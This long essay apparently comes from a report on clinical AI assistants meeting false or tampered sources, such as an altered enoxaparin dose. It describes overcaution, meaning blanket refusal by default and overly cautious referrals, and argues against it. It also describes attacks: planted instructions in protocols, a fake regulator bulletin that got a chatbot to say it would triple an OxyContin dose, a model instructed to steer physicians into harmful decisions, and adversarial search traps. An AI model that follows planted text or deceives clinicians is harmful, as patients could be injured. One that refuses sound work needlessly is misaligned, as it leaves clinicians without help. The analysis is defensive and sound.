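Flagging the false dose to the doctor doesn't remove it from the folder. If the hospital has given the assistant a way to send reports, the assistant has to decide which doubts are worth reporting.

A mistyped weight in one chart usually doesn't need to be reported beyond the clinician, who can correct it. A dangerous dose in a shared protocol should go to the medication safety staff even if it looks like an innocent slip, because every patient who needs the drug is at risk. Security staff should hear about it too if there are signs of a deliberate change, such as text addressed to a language model, an edit by an unfamiliar account after the approval date, or the same strange dose appearing in several files on one day. A strange dose alone isn't enough, because a security team that got a report about every odd number would soon stop reading them.

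The report should include the file's location and version, the time of retrieval, the reference that the dose conflicts with, and any signs of a deliberate change. It should also include an exact copy of the passage the assistant received, because an intruder could restore the original text before anyone looks. If the system keeps records of earlier answers, the report should list those that relied on the file, so that safety staff can find patients who may already have received the dose. Security staff seldom need the patients' names. If the file contains a planted instruction, the report should mark it as quoted text, since another language model may later summarize the report.

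Forty doctors may ask about enoxaparin in a week, so the assistant should update one report per file instead of sending forty. It should still flag the dose to each doctor, because the safety staff may not read the report until the next morning.

There seems to be little research on this kind of reporting. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* tested 20 models with and without a brief cue to "verify or escalate if unsafe", but the cue doesn't specify whom the model should contact or what it should tell them.

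### Hedges that inform and disclaimers that don't

If an assistant adds "AI can make mistakes, so consult a professional" to every answer, the warning appears as often with a sound protocol as with a false one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader learns nothing from it about whether a particular dose is right. A hospital may want new users to see the warning once, but repeating it under every answer mainly teaches them to skip the last line.

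A conditional answer is more useful. "65 mg once a day if her clearance is below 30, and 65 mg every 12 hours if it is 30 or above" shows the doctor which fact decides the dose. She can repeat the creatinine test, and the answer will still hold if the chart is wrong. But she must be able to check the condition, and it must address the doubt. "If the protocol is correct, give 97.5 mg" is also conditional, but it leaves her to resolve the doubt herself and still gives her the dangerous dose.

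A stated probability can also help if the reader knows what it refers to. "80% confident" might mean that the assistant has probably quoted the protocol accurately, that the protocol is probably wrong, or that the label's dose probably suits this woman. The assistant would be much clearer if it said, "About half of protocols with a dose this far above the label turn out to be wrong."

A figure such as "80%" would have to come from a count of real protocols, because a model's own stated confidence is still a poor guide, although training may improve it. For now, it is usually safer to hedge by making the answer conditional on something a doctor can verify, such as a creatinine result, than by giving a percentage the doctor can't check.

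*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that models can lead people to worse decisions through language alone. It recommends avoiding overconfident or one-sided explanations and presenting uncertainty and alternatives. The two label regimens in the doctor's flag do this without a general caveat.

### Corrections that readers miss

A model may recognize that a statement is false and still fail to make that clear to the reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how clearly models correct false statements and whether readers take in the correction. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements made from multiple-choice exam questions and divided equally among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

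In one version of the test, the user asked whether the statement was true, which showed whether the model could recognize the falsehood. In the others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it, which showed whether the model would mention the falsehood unasked. Models generally objected less often when the user wanted help with something else, though the gap was small for the two Qwen models. Models also objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. A doctor who asks for a dose from the hospital's protocol is in much the same position as a student who asks for help with a statement from a textbook.

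Of the replies to requests for help, 65.3% contained some objection. Typically, fewer than half of those replies stated outright that the claim was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification." In 29.4% of all the replies to requests for help, the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them.

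The researchers then tested whether readers noticed, using 300 paid online participants, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each participant read five model replies to false statements and rated how accurate each statement was before and after reading. Depending on the group, the replies contained an explicit correction, an indirect one, agreement followed by an indirect correction, or only agreement. The participants thought they were judging search terms, so, like doctors looking up a dose, they weren't looking for errors.

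After an indirect correction, 28.7% of the English speakers' ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate, compared with 46.7% after an explicit correction. The German figures were almost the same, at 28.6% and 43.8%. Only explicit correction reliably moved English and German speakers toward the truth, but even then more than half of their ratings didn't mark the statement as inaccurate.

Repetition may explain some of that difference. The explicit replies called the statement false several times, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of objection. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect correction significantly changed beliefs, which doesn't fit the pattern. The reason is unclear because each language group read different statements and the Chinese speakers were more educated on average. The participants weren't clinicians, and the false claims came from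 a user's question, not a retrieved file.

Still, the study gives an assistant good reason to flag its doubt in the first sentence, before the protocol's dose, and to avoid praising the protocol. Making models more suspicious in general is a cruder remedy. When models had to begin their replies with "Wait a minute", they objected to more of the false statements, but some also objected to more of the true ones.

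### Whether the doctor is an adequate safeguard

A hospital might argue that unclear flags matter less than they seem to, because a trained doctor reads every answer and makes the final decision. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors resist bad advice. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. With an AI's help, the physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases.

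Each physician used the same model twice without knowing that its instructions differed. The researchers told it to steer the physician toward correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other, as classified by expert consensus. Harmful decisions rose from 2% with the helpful instructions to 49% with the harmful ones, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

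With the hostile AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when the AI was helpful. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them.

This is strong evidence that doctors can miss bad advice in their own specialty, but it bears only indirectly on corrupted sources, and the 49% doesn't estimate how often doctors would follow one. The model in the experiment was trying to mislead. In a conversation, it could choose arguments to suit the physician and answer objections with more false reasons. An assistant that has read a false protocol isn't trying to mislead. If the doctor asks, it can show her the protocol the dose came from or quote the label. It may also doubt the protocol and flag it, and neither condition in the experiment included an honest assistant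 that did so.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, came closer to that situation by using an AI that was wrong but not hostile. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. The AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The doctors saw each result immediately.

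The doctors nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors didn't realize it. However, they had no prior knowledge of the disease or the drug. Many doctors already know the usual dose of enoxaparin, so they should have a better chance of noticing an error in it.

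Doctors can also read a false document without an assistant to interpret it. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which 20 German emergency and trauma physicians each read four AI-written research abstracts. The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 false ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, so their willingness to act was only weak evidence that an abstract was accurate. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the physicians were reporting what they would do, not treating patients.

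Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with ones in which the AI ran unseen in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for those who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Counting only the 29 would overstate how many of the physicians' errors were due to the AI.

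Doctors catch some errors, and so do nurses, who made up most of the participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. A hospital should treat its clinicians as a partial safeguard that works better with a specific warning to check, and the assistant should still flag its doubts when clinicians are there to review its answers.

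### How many flags to raise

If clinicians miss so much, there is a decent case for an assistant flagging every doubt it has. A flag takes seconds to read and could prevent a fatal overdose. The assistant may also misjudge which doubts are important, and flagging them all would leave that decision to a clinician.

Hospitals already use a similar kind of warning, the drug interaction alert, which tells a prescriber that two drugs may be dangerous together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. Clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. One explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop considering each one carefully.

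Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts were about combining two anticoagulants, one of them a low molecular weight heparin, the class that includes enoxaparin. Doctors who prescribe enoxaparin may therefore be especially used to dismissing warnings about it.

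Even alerts that change prescriptions may not help patients much. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

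Flags from an AI assistant could do better, because the clinician has asked a question and the flag can take her patient's own results into account. The teaching hospital traced many of its false alarms to software that ignored such results. But clinicians can also tire of language models. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians lost confidence in it after it gave advice that didn't fit, and ignored many of its beneficial recommendations.

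Clinicians can therefore catch more errors when the assistant raises fewer flags. Suppose an assistant has 100 doubts in a week, 10 of which concern real errors. If it flags all 100 and clinicians act on 20%, they will catch about 2 of the errors. If it flags only the 20 most serious doubts, which include 7 of the errors, and clinicians act on half, they will catch about 3.5. Clinicians will catch more errors with the shorter list as long as they act on more than 29% of it.

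This example assumes that clinicians dismiss flags at random. If they mostly dismiss the unimportant ones, as the pharmacists' reviews suggest, flagging everything would work better than it does here. The numbers are also invented, but a trial in nine intensive care units supports the general idea. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software alerted staff only to those.

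The seriousness of the alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Reminders achieved very little, making up 42% of all alerts but only about 1.3% of interceptions. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the label alone doesn't explain the difference in interception rates.

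An assistant should therefore flag a doubt prominently to a clinician only when following the source could seriously harm the patient. The doubt about the enoxaparin dose easily meets that standard. The assistant can send lesser doubts, such as a missing version number, to the people who maintain the protocols, who can review them in batches while no patient is waiting. Limiting prominent flags matters most for suspicions of tampering, because at realistic rates of tampering nearly all of them would be false.

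There is no well-established limit on the number of flags per day. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show that the alerts caused these differences. A hospital that used those numbers as a rough guide would also have to count the alerts its other software produces.

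The hospital can instead watch how often clinicians act on the assistant's flags, and have pharmacists review a sample of the flags that clinicians dismiss. If most dismissals are correct, the assistant is flagging too much. If clinicians are dismissing real errors, the flags may be unclear, or there may be so many that nobody reads them. Once pharmacy has explained an unusual dose, the assistant can stop flagging it for the patients the explanation covers, until someone edits the file.

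## Refusing to answer or to act

An assistant that flags the false enoxaparin dose still answers the doctor's question. It could instead refuse, and a refusal can cover anything from one line of a protocol to the whole conversation.

### Four kinds of refusal

Suppose the doctor asks what dose to give the 72-year-old woman, and the assistant has the hospital's protocol, the drug's label and the patient's chart. Suppose it can also enter orders. It could refuse in four ways:

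| What the assistant declines | In the enoxaparin case | What the doctor loses |
|---|---|---|
| One document | It answers from the label and the chart, and leaves out the whole protocol | The protocol's sound advice, such as its bleeding precautions |
| One claim | It uses the protocol's precautions but won't recommend 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours | Very little |
| The whole question | It gives no dose and sends her to the pharmacy | The label's dose and the warning about the patient's kidneys |
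| An action | It explains the conflict but doesn't enter the order | The minute it takes to enter the order herself |

If only one line is in doubt, such as a dose that a pharmacist may have misread from a table, the assistant can decline to use that line alone. If there are signs that someone altered the file on purpose, it should set the whole document aside. Either way, it has to tell the doctor what it left out, or she will assume that the protocol agrees with the label.

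Refusing to answer any part of a doctor's question is the least helpful response, and it is seldom necessary. If a patient's chart listed two weights, 65 kg and 143 kg, with no sign of which was right, the assistant could still give the label's dose per kilogram and ask someone to weigh the patient.

### Whether silence is safe

The argument for refusing by default is that a wrong answer can kill a patient, which silence cannot do, so the assistant should stop answering when it doubts a source. If it says nothing, the patient still has her doctors and pharmacists, whereas a false dose adds a new danger. The rule is also easy to test, and it doesn't rely on the model to separate the sound lines of a corrupted document from the false ones, which models have done badly in tests.

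The first premise is true. Enoxaparin at 4.5 times the amount a patient may need could cause a fatal bleed.

Refusing to answer can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a wasp stings a man at a remote campsite. His face swells and he struggles to breathe. These are signs of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. He carries an adrenaline auto-injector, but his friend has never used one and asks an assistant what to do. The assistant finds a first-aid page that recommends an antihistamine tablet and a 30-minute wait before any injection. It has good reason to doubt the page, because the standard advice is to inject the adrenaline immediately and call emergency services. If it refuses to answer, the friend may search again and follow the same page. The assistant should instead ignore the page and give the standard advice, which will have appeared many times in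 its training data.

A defender of refusal could reply that any sensible refusal would include "call emergency services", and that a dispatcher can talk the friend through the injection. That would be much better than nothing, but the assistant would no longer be silent, and the friend would still need to know about the injection if the call didn't connect.

Refusing to answer is much safer when the question can wait. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take her statin, a common cholesterol drug, in the morning instead of the evening, and the leaflet the assistant retrieves contradicts itself. She can keep taking it in the evening until she sees her pharmacist on Monday, so the assistant does almost no harm by refusing.

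Waiting is harmless only if it ends, though, and people die because they go without treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. The estimate is good evidence that inaction can be deadly, but it doesn't show how often people die for lack of an answer, because many of those patients could not afford the drug or chose to stop taking it.

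The enoxaparin case is in between. The woman has a clot and can't wait until Monday, but the hospital's pharmacist may be able to answer within minutes.

Refusing by default amounts to setting L, the loss from ignoring a sound source, to zero in the decision rule for doubtful sources. Every source has some chance of being wrong, so the rule then forbids following any of them.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Doubt about a source is a reason to stop relying on it, but the assistant may have others. An assistant that refused almost everything, as the medical model MediPhi did, would be useless to a doctor.

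### Shutting the assistant down

If an assistant ends the exchange whenever it finds doubtful text, anyone who can plant such text can shut it down. This is easier than getting it to recommend a false dose such as 97.5 mg, because the dose has to look plausible, while any crude falsehood will make the assistant refuse, and more obvious ones work better.

A consumer assistant searches the web, where false claims about vaccines and cancer cures are common. If it refused to answer whenever it found a doubtful page, nobody would need access to a hospital's files to make it refuse, and it would give no answer on subjects where people badly need a sound one.

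An intruder could also use refusals to cause a specific error. If someone plants an absurd sentence in the current enoxaparin protocol, the assistant refuses to answer, and a hurried doctor may use an old printout that omits the reduced dose for patients with poor kidney function. Such a patient would then get twice the labeled dose, even though the assistant recommended nothing.

Refusing to answer can be easier to detect than giving a false answer. If the assistant stops answering everyone, staff will notice within the hour, while a false dose can go unnoticed for months. This advantage applies mainly to a total shutdown, because an assistant that refuses only questions about one drug looks much like one that is being careful.

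The assistant can limit the damage by refusing only what the evidence calls into question. If someone adds an absurd dose to each of a hospital's 400 protocols, the assistant should stop relying on them, tell the staff, and answer from drug labels and national guidelines. The doctors can then keep using the assistant during the day or two they are without their local protocols. A planted instruction to stop answering should have even less effect, because a document has no authority over the assistant.

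### An AI that renews prescriptions

An assistant with read-only access to charts can't enter an enoxaparin order, but in Utah an AI already renews prescriptions. The state can waive some of its own rules so that a company can test a product under supervision, and the New York company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions under such an arrangement since January 2026. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

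The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The list of drugs it may renew excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and injectables, such as enoxaparin.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets rules for uncertain cases. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The patient photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the AI compares the photo with prescription records from the Surescripts network. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. The AI must also refer cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information, or suggest that the drug is causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can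 also ask for a doctor.

The agreement handles doubt about the label differently. If the AI can't read the label or match the name on it to the patient, it tells her that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. This may prevent fraud, but it gives almost no help to someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Frequently Asked Questions* seems to improve on this, because it lists a mismatch in identity or records among the reasons for passing a case to a person. It also tells companies to treat such a referral as the tool working correctly.

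### The false bulletin

In January, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, the researchers cited a bulletin from a made-up regulator, and the chatbot said it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid.

Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle replied that the Utah pilot uses a structurally different system, which gets the patient's medications from their records, checks doses against outside databases, and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed. The state sided with the company, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

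The test is good evidence that the chatbot would accept a false document, but it doesn't show that anyone could have obtained the drug. If the pilot works as described, the AI would be unable to prescribe an opioid or triple a dose even if it believed a false bulletin.

These limits don't protect people who ask the public chatbot for advice. Even in the pilot, an AI that can only renew prescriptions can still renew a drug that the patient should have stopped. According to the state's memorandum, a recent discharge summary may show that a hospital discontinued a drug while the dispensing data still list the prescription as active. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI has no conflict to detect and so no reason to call a doctor.

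### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

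The state declined the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the AI had to refer any case with conflicting information. The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

The state's answer was reasonable for the phase the pilot was in, but it doesn't settle the board's objection to the later phases. In phase one, doctors check each renewal before it goes out. In phase two they check each one afterward, and in phase three they check only 5% to 10% a month. The original agreement ended phase one after 250 patients. The state has since tightened this by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines, and its own approval, before that group can move on.

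Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the other 6 or 7. A second doctor considered most of these renewals appropriate, leaving about 2 that neither doctor found appropriate. The AI did not recommend renewal for the remaining 28 requests. When it referred a case for clinical reasons, reviewers considered the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small, and all the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

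Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This would help patients whom the AI refers needlessly, but a wrong renewal is a more serious error than a needless referral. A needless referral takes up a doctor's time and causes some delay, while in phase three a wrong renewal would usually reach the patient without a doctor seeing it. The company may also have an incentive to approve too much, because the agreement lists the AI's approval rate among its benchmarks. The state says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases.

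### Where the pilot stands

The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, but the pilot appears to have continued. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) described it on December 1 as still running. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

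The Utah radio station KUER reported that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. Each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave phase one, so at most two groups could have qualified by then.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. Even if that is right, zero events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 200. And if doctors approved those renewals first, the record can't show how safe the AI would be without their review.

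On November 24, the state's AI office posted a draft law that would allow AI systems to act before a clinician's review only under a supervised agreement like Doctronic's. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Checking only a sample or checking afterward doesn't count. By that definition, phases two and three of the pilot would have no meaningful review, although the state could still permit them.

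### Advice and action

The dispute in Utah is partly about whether an AI should need stronger evidence to act than to advise. The American College of Physicians (2026) thinks it should, and opposes autonomous prescription renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers isn't enough, because researchers also need to know whether the AI misses clinically important problems. Bressman (2026) points out in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that a human earns the authority to prescribe through years of education, supervised training and licensing, and he wants a comparable system for AI.

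The strictness makes sense because a doctor can reject advice. The decision rule gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. With invented values of 100 for H and 5 for L, an AI that acts alone should rely on a source it can't check only if the chance of corruption is below 4.8%. If the AI only advises, and the doctor catches half of the wrong doses, H falls to 50 and the limit rises to 9.1%, about twice as high.

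However, this difference depends on having a doctor to catch errors. If a patient at home follows a chatbot's advice about her own tablets, nobody catches the error, and the limit is the same as for an action. She may be worse protected than a patient in Doctronic's Utah pilot, whose prescription renewal goes to a pharmacist who can question it. Developers can also restrict actions more tightly than conversation. For example, the pilot can't change a dose, but Doctronic's public chatbot could recommend one.

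Refusing to act can harm patients too. Pavelle and Oskowitz argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients go without medication while they wait for renewals (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). They cite the 125,000 deaths, which exaggerates how many deaths faster renewals could prevent. Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. But the American College of Physicians also accepts that wrongly interrupting treatment can cause serious harm.

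In Utah, pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If regulators allowed it, an AI with doubts about a renewal could similarly authorize a short supply and ask a doctor to review the case before the supply runs out. This wouldn't be suitable when the drug itself may be the danger, such as an anticoagulant for a patient with black stools.

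The state's memorandum proposes stricter rules for the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Before each refill, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent use of interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need a doctor's visit and a kidney test at about 90 days. The standard for acting should depend on how much harm the drug can do and who will still check the decision, since a single rule for all actions would be too strict for an antihistamine or too lax for an anticoagulant.

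For the enoxaparin protocol, this helps when the hospital confirms the dose but gives no reason. The doctor can multiply 1.5 by 65 herself, so refusing to tell her that the injection would be 97.5 mg protects nobody. The assistant can give her the figure, as long as it first repeats that the conflict with the label is unexplained. It should leave entering the order to the doctor, because a nurse who sees an order in the system may assume that someone has resolved the conflict. It should also tell the doctor immediately that it has not entered the order, so that the patient doesn't miss an injection.

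## Checking a source against other evidence

When an assistant holds back an enoxaparin order because the hospital's protocol conflicts with the drug's label, someone still has to find out which dose is right. This requires a cross-check, which tests a source's claim against independent evidence, meaning evidence that isn't more likely to contain an error because the source contains the same one. The evidence has to be independent because a check is useful only if it would probably have given a different result had the source been wrong.

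### Why three copies count as one

Suppose an assistant has no idea whether a dose is right, so it starts at 50%, and a page about the drug will give this dose 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. One page that gives the dose has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the chance that the dose is right to 90%. If three people independently wrote three such pages, the ratios multiply to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and the chance that the dose is wrong falls to 1 in 730.

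Now suppose the three passages all come from one page, which someone may have altered before two other sites copied it. The copies will agree with the first page whether the dose is right or wrong, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 9 × 1 × 1 = 9, and the chance of an error is still 1 in 10.

The assistant often can't tell whether pages are copies of one another. If there is a one-in-five chance that all three are the same page, they will all support the dose with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9³, or 0.763, when it is right, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 0.0208, when it is wrong. The ratio is about 37, compared with 729 if the pages were known to be independent, so even a modest chance of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

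| What the assistant has read | Likelihood ratio | Chance the dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| Three independent pages | 729 | 1 in 730 |
| Three copies of one page | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| Three pages with a 20% chance of being copies | 37 | 1 in 38 |

Some models count copies as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models with news reports about invented people, so the models had no other information about them. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger open model, the figure rose from 21% to 90%.

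Identical copies didn't significantly increase Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims. When a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one story, the model accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected every true one. It probably took the note as a general warning, because a model that was counting sources would have treated the reprints like a single report, and Gemini had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report.

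Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), however, cites one experiment in which word-for-word duplicates left accuracy unchanged, and another in which reworded repetition changed models' answers more readily than the same number of diverse documents did. If rewording is what matters, the risk is growing, because a language model can now reword a page in seconds.

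Software can group the copies and show the model only one from each group. In a simulated news stream, this cut the share of copied lies that the four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and lowered the share of true claims they accepted by at most about 4 points. However, the software compared wording, so it linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten.

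Metales and colleagues therefore also measured how many of a report's names, numbers and quotations were missing from the earlier report. This measure caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of ordinary articles that came from the same source as another article. The measure may work poorly in medicine, because two sound, separately written pages about enoxaparin should contain the same drug, doses and kidney cutoff. A hospital could instead record which documents its staff adapted from which, so the assistant doesn't have to guess.

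### An altered dose and a deleted allergy

Suppose the 72-year-old woman also develops pneumonia. She is allergic to penicillin, but her chart no longer lists the allergy, either because someone deleted the entry or a software change dropped it. A doctor asks the assistant for an antibiotic, and it recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin often used for pneumonia. The drug could kill her, even though the recommendation may agree with the guideline, the drug's label and everything the model learned in training.

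General knowledge is enough to catch the altered enoxaparin dose, but the training data contains no information about this woman's allergies. That would also be true for a more capable model, even if it had more information about penicillin.

| Check | Altered enoxaparin dose | Deleted penicillin allergy | How it can fail to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | Will often catch it | Can't catch it | The model learned the same error in training |
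| A second guideline | Will often catch it | Can't catch it | Its writers adapted it from the first |
| The drug label | Should catch it | Warns about allergic patients but can't identify them | The "label" is a copy in the same folder |
| The rest of the record | May show an earlier, lower dose | May mention an old reaction | Staff copied the notes from the same list |
| The patient | Seldom knows the right dose | Usually knows | She is repeating what she read in her chart |
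| A colleague | A pharmacist should catch it | Helps if the colleague knows or asks the patient | The colleague opens the same file |

For the dose, the label is probably the best single check, because nobody with access to the hospital's folder can edit the original.

For the allergy, the assistant can search the record for past reactions, or for an infection that a doctor treated with an unusual substitute for penicillin. As with the copied weight, it should consider where each note got its information. One older letter that describes hives and wheezing after a penicillin tablet is stronger evidence than ten recent notes that all copied "no known allergies" from the same list. But allergists sometimes remove a penicillin allergy from the record after testing shows that the patient tolerates the drug, so the assistant should also look for a test result before it calls the deletion a mistake.

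The simplest check is to ask the woman whether she has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. Her memory doesn't depend on the chart, and the question takes a few seconds. Some patients call ordinary nausea an allergy, so a "yes" needs a follow-up question about what happened. If she is too ill to answer, a relative or her usual pharmacy may know.

The assistant should suggest asking about penicillin allergy before any first dose of the drug, even if the chart looks normal. The assistant can notice a wrong dose because it looks odd, but a chart with a deleted allergy may look just like that of a patient who never had one.

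### Checks that share a weakness

Whether two sources are independent depends on the kind of error being checked for. Comparing two national guidelines that rely on the same clinical trial is a good way to catch typing mistakes in either one. But if the trial was fraudulent, the guidelines' agreement is no stronger evidence than the trial itself.

An attacker who controls the assistant's search tool can return a false protocol and then, when the assistant looks for the label to check it, return a false label that matches. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five leading AI agents false search results and invented networks of references. In other runs, they set traps that sent agents into endless loops. Over more than 11,000 runs, resistance to one kind of attack often came with greater vulnerability to the other. Telling an assistant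 to keep checking until it is certain may therefore give an attacker another way to stop it. A hospital could instead connect the assistant directly to an official collection of labels and limit how many steps a check may take.

A second AI model is cheap to consult and always available, but it may have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These were legal questions, but the problem doesn't seem specific to law. An objection from a second model is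 a good reason to check the source again, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than a pharmacist's would be.

### What a model knows from memory

A model's own knowledge is the quickest check, and a false document in the folder can't have altered it. Its main weakness is that it can become outdated as medicine changes. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, using a benchmark named TempoMed-Bench. They traced successive versions of real guidelines from the same organizations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on the changes. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know."

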